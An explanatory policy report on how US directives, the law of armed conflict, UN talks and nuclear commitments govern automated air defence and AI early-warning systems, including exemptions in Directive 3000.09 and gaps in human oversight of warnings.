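US rules let a base or ship fire automatically at incoming missiles if someone supervises the system and the military has tested it. No treaty deals specifically with AI in air defence or early warning. The law of armed conflict applies to a defensive shot as it does to any other attack, but it protects civilians rather than friendly aircrews. Governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but most of these promises cover only the decision to launch, not the warning that might prompt it.

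| Rule | Binding? | Who can check? | Failure it addresses | Covers early warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Pentagon | Pentagon testers, Congress and its auditors | Weak testing, confusing displays, shots outside set limits | No |
| Law of armed conflict | Yes | The military itself, sometimes a court | Careless identification of civilian aircraft | Only if a warning leads to a shot |
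| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No rules yet | Undecided | Unpredictable or unsupervised firing | Unlikely |
| US policy on people in nuclear decisions, 2022 and 2024 | On US agencies, but perhaps revoked | The government itself, Congress | Unchecked warnings and launches | Yes |
| US-China nuclear statement, 2024 | No | Nobody outside the two governments | Software ordering a launch | Not mentioned |
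| US law on AI and nuclear safeguards, 2024 | States a policy, sets no penalty | Congress | Software carrying out or faking a launch order | Not mentioned |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | No | Nobody | Software starting a nuclear decision | Barely |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | No published terms | The two governments | Misreading an AI incident | Possibly |

### What Directive 3000.09 exempts

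The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and then review it every year. As of December 2026 the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text still seems to be in force, though it may soon change.

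The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Patriot in automatic mode fits this definition, even though its software follows fixed rules. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A similar group must approve it again before troops receive it.

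Most air defence avoids this review. The directive exempts weapons that have only a semi-autonomous mode, in which a person picks the targets. It also exempts an autonomous weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop an engagement.
- It fires at "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people.
- It provides local defence against an attack that is very sudden or large enough to overwhelm the defence.
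- It protects a base with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board.

A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.

The Department of Defense broadened the exemption in 2023. The previous version covered only fixed defence of staffed bases and weapons carried on board the ship or vehicle they protected. The 2023 version adds "networked defense", which allows the launcher to be away from what it protects. This suits the Army's battle command system.

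It is less clear whether Golden Dome would qualify in its fully automated setting. A Patriot battery guarding an air base provides local defence, but it is hard to describe an orbital interceptor that attacks a missile over another continent as local. If the Pentagon reads "local" strictly, those interceptors would need senior review. If it treats the whole country as one defended site, the exemption could cover the whole system.

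The word "materiel" is also a poor fit for crewed aircraft. The exemption depends on intended use, so an officer could classify a system as exempt because it is meant to fire at missiles. Such a system can still hit crewed aircraft by mistake. Patriot was meant to fire at missiles when it destroyed a Tornado and an F/A-18 in 2003.

### What an exempt system still has to do

Exempt weapons skip the senior review but must still meet the directive's other requirements. Testers must check the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The system must finish an engagement within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more instructions from them. That rule addresses failures like the F/A-18 shootdown, which began with a false missile track.

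The display must show trained operators which actions they need to take and which the system will take. It must also show the system's status, which would include faults like the one in the Gettysburg's IFF equipment. The services must test later changes too, so they could not send a retrained model to a battery without testing it. But retraining a model in an exempt weapon would not trigger a senior review, whereas a substantial change to a non-exempt weapon's algorithms could.

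The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the text neither defines "appropriate" nor names anyone to decide what it means. The flexibility is reasonable because some threats leave a crew far less time than others, but it makes a violation hard to prove. For example, a commander who gave one operator 50 tracks to supervise could argue that this was appropriate in a mass raid.

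Official statements can make the requirement sound stricter than it is. In a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Patriot and Aegis can select targets and fire without an order, so the statement is true of them only if "AI" excludes fixed-rule automation. The same report describes targeting guidance, revised in April 2026, that forecasts a shift towards AI starting actions while people monitor it.

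The directive doesn't apply to early warning software, because it is not a weapon, unless the Pentagon counts it as part of a weapon system. A model that wrongly reports an attack could therefore cause an interceptor launch or alarm a president without having gone through the directive's tests.

### Who checks the Pentagon

The directive is an internal order, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The Pentagon's test office approves the test plans for major programmes. Programme staff should record why they consider a weapon exempt, once before development and once before fielding. Those records would help an auditor, but outsiders can't normally read them.

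Congress's auditors, the GAO, provided a rare outside check in October 2026. They surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a 2021 memo with less force than the directive. Missing plans for monitoring are still a concern for air defence, because a confidence score can become unreliable when conditions change.

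The Pentagon is also trying to approve counter-drone weapons faster. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the Pentagon's announcement of an October 2026 memo. Under the memo, legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days, and officials may grant temporary approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November.

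Faster approval could help units like the one at Port Shuaiba, but the process also gives officials an incentive to approve requests. An official who refuses one must explain why in writing to a task force, while the announcement mentions no such duty for approvals. However, the memo requires another safety review if a material change creates a new risk. Retraining a classifier should count as such a change, but the review depends on someone recognising that it does.

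In a June letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how it would stop enemies from manipulating autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that he worried about the risks of rewriting the directive so quickly. Congress could limit the Pentagon's freedom by putting rules into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision in the annual defence bill that would keep people in authority over lethal force. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

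### How the law of armed conflict applies to a defensive shot

A crew that shoots down an incoming aircraft is carrying out an attack in the legal sense. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary "whether in offence or in defence". The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but customary law still requires them to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. These basic duties also apply to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

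A missile or attack drone is a lawful target, so the difficulty is establishing that a track is one. The law sets no required probability, but a crew must do what it reasonably can to check with the time and equipment it has. A crew with nine minutes before a suspected slow drone arrives could be expected to call the aircraft by radio and consult air traffic control, whereas a crew with 10 seconds to judge a suspected missile could not.

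Well before an attack, officers can take precautions such as closing airspace, testing the IFF equipment and checking that a radar is pointing north. If software saves a crew 20 seconds, another check may become feasible, and a commander who uses up that time by giving the crew more tracks should have to justify doing so. The crew must also consider where debris will fall. Over a city, the expected harm from debris will usually be smaller than the harm from letting a warhead through, but this may not be true of a small drone heading for open ground.

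These rules largely do not cover friendly aircraft, because the law protects civilians from attack but does not forbid mistakes against one's own side. Military safety rules and discipline therefore govern most of the shootdowns since 2003 that involved US or allied forces. Testing and crew procedures matter more in such cases than any new treaty on civilian protection.

A state can be responsible for killing civilians by mistake even if nobody committed a crime. A war crime generally requires intent, and a crew that honestly mistook an airliner for a missile may not have had it. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air 655, without accepting legal liability. In 2023 Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine brought a case against Iran at the International Court of Justice over Flight 752. Settlements and court cases are both slow, and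 the military that fired holds most of the evidence.

NSPM-11 keeps commanders and agency heads accountable as AI improves, so an officer can't simply blame the software. But an officer who switches on automatic mode may not know that the model was never trained on aircraft with broken IFF equipment, and the engineers who do know have no authority over the decision to fire. A record of each model version, its test results and its known weaknesses would make it easier to decide who should have acted.

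### What the UN talks agreed

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate binding rules. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

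About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out, which might include those with the most advanced air defences.

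Countries have not agreed on the definitions that would determine whether the rules cover air defence. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) cautions that not every automated defence system is a lethal autonomous weapon. Under a definition like the Pentagon's, Patriot and Aegis would count as lethal autonomous weapons when in automatic mode, whether or not they used machine learning.

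The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under those rules, AI air and missile defences would probably be restricted rather than banned. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles would belong in the restricted group. A battery that can also shoot down crewed aircraft is harder to classify, and a learned model whose behaviour changes with the weather might count as unpredictable.

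Compliance would be difficult to check because the convention has no inspectors and a launcher looks the same from outside in semi-automatic and automatic mode. Inspectors would need the software settings and firing records, which no military is likely to hand over in wartime. Countries might more easily agree to exchange information on how they test such weapons.

### Which nuclear promises reach early warning

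In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends this commitment to early warning. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In October 2024, the Biden administration also prohibited US agencies from using AI to remove the human from the loop. This ban may no longer apply, because NSPM-11 revoked some of Biden's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

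Even this wording would permit a weak safeguard. An officer who reads a model's conclusion aloud to the president counts as a human in the loop, but can't catch an error without the sensor data that officers had in 1979. A stronger rule would require both a person and a comparison of data from separate sensors.

The other commitments are narrower. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political statement with no inspections or penalties, and it does not cover early warning. A US defence law passed the following month declares that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's launch order requires positive human action. The law also mentions checking that orders are genuine, but does not mention checking whether a reported attack is real. A bill introduced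 in 2023 would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution calls for human control and oversight, so that these systems do not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves, and asks nuclear powers to publish policies committing them to this. A model that gave a president a false warning of 200 incoming missiles could still comply, because it would not be starting such a decision.

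The US vote did not necessarily mean that the United States opposed human control, which it had endorsed a year earlier. A nuclear power can object that the resolution gives too little weight to AI's possible benefits, or that openness about command systems could help an enemy. The second objection is reasonable for technical details, but a government could promise, without revealing how its sensors work, that a person will check the raw sensor data.

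### The US-China incident channel

The United States announced on 25 September 2026 that it had agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. Neither government appears to have published procedures for the channel or reported using it, so there is no public evidence yet that it has reduced any risk.

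It could help after a visible mistake, for example if one side's software fired interceptors at a false track and the other side saw the launch. To help with a nuclear warning, it would have to connect the officers on watch within minutes. Norway gave notice of a launch in 1995, but the notice never reached the radar operators. The two governments would also need to agree on what counts as an AI incident, since in the first minutes of an alarm nobody may know whether a model, a faulty chip or a real missile caused it.
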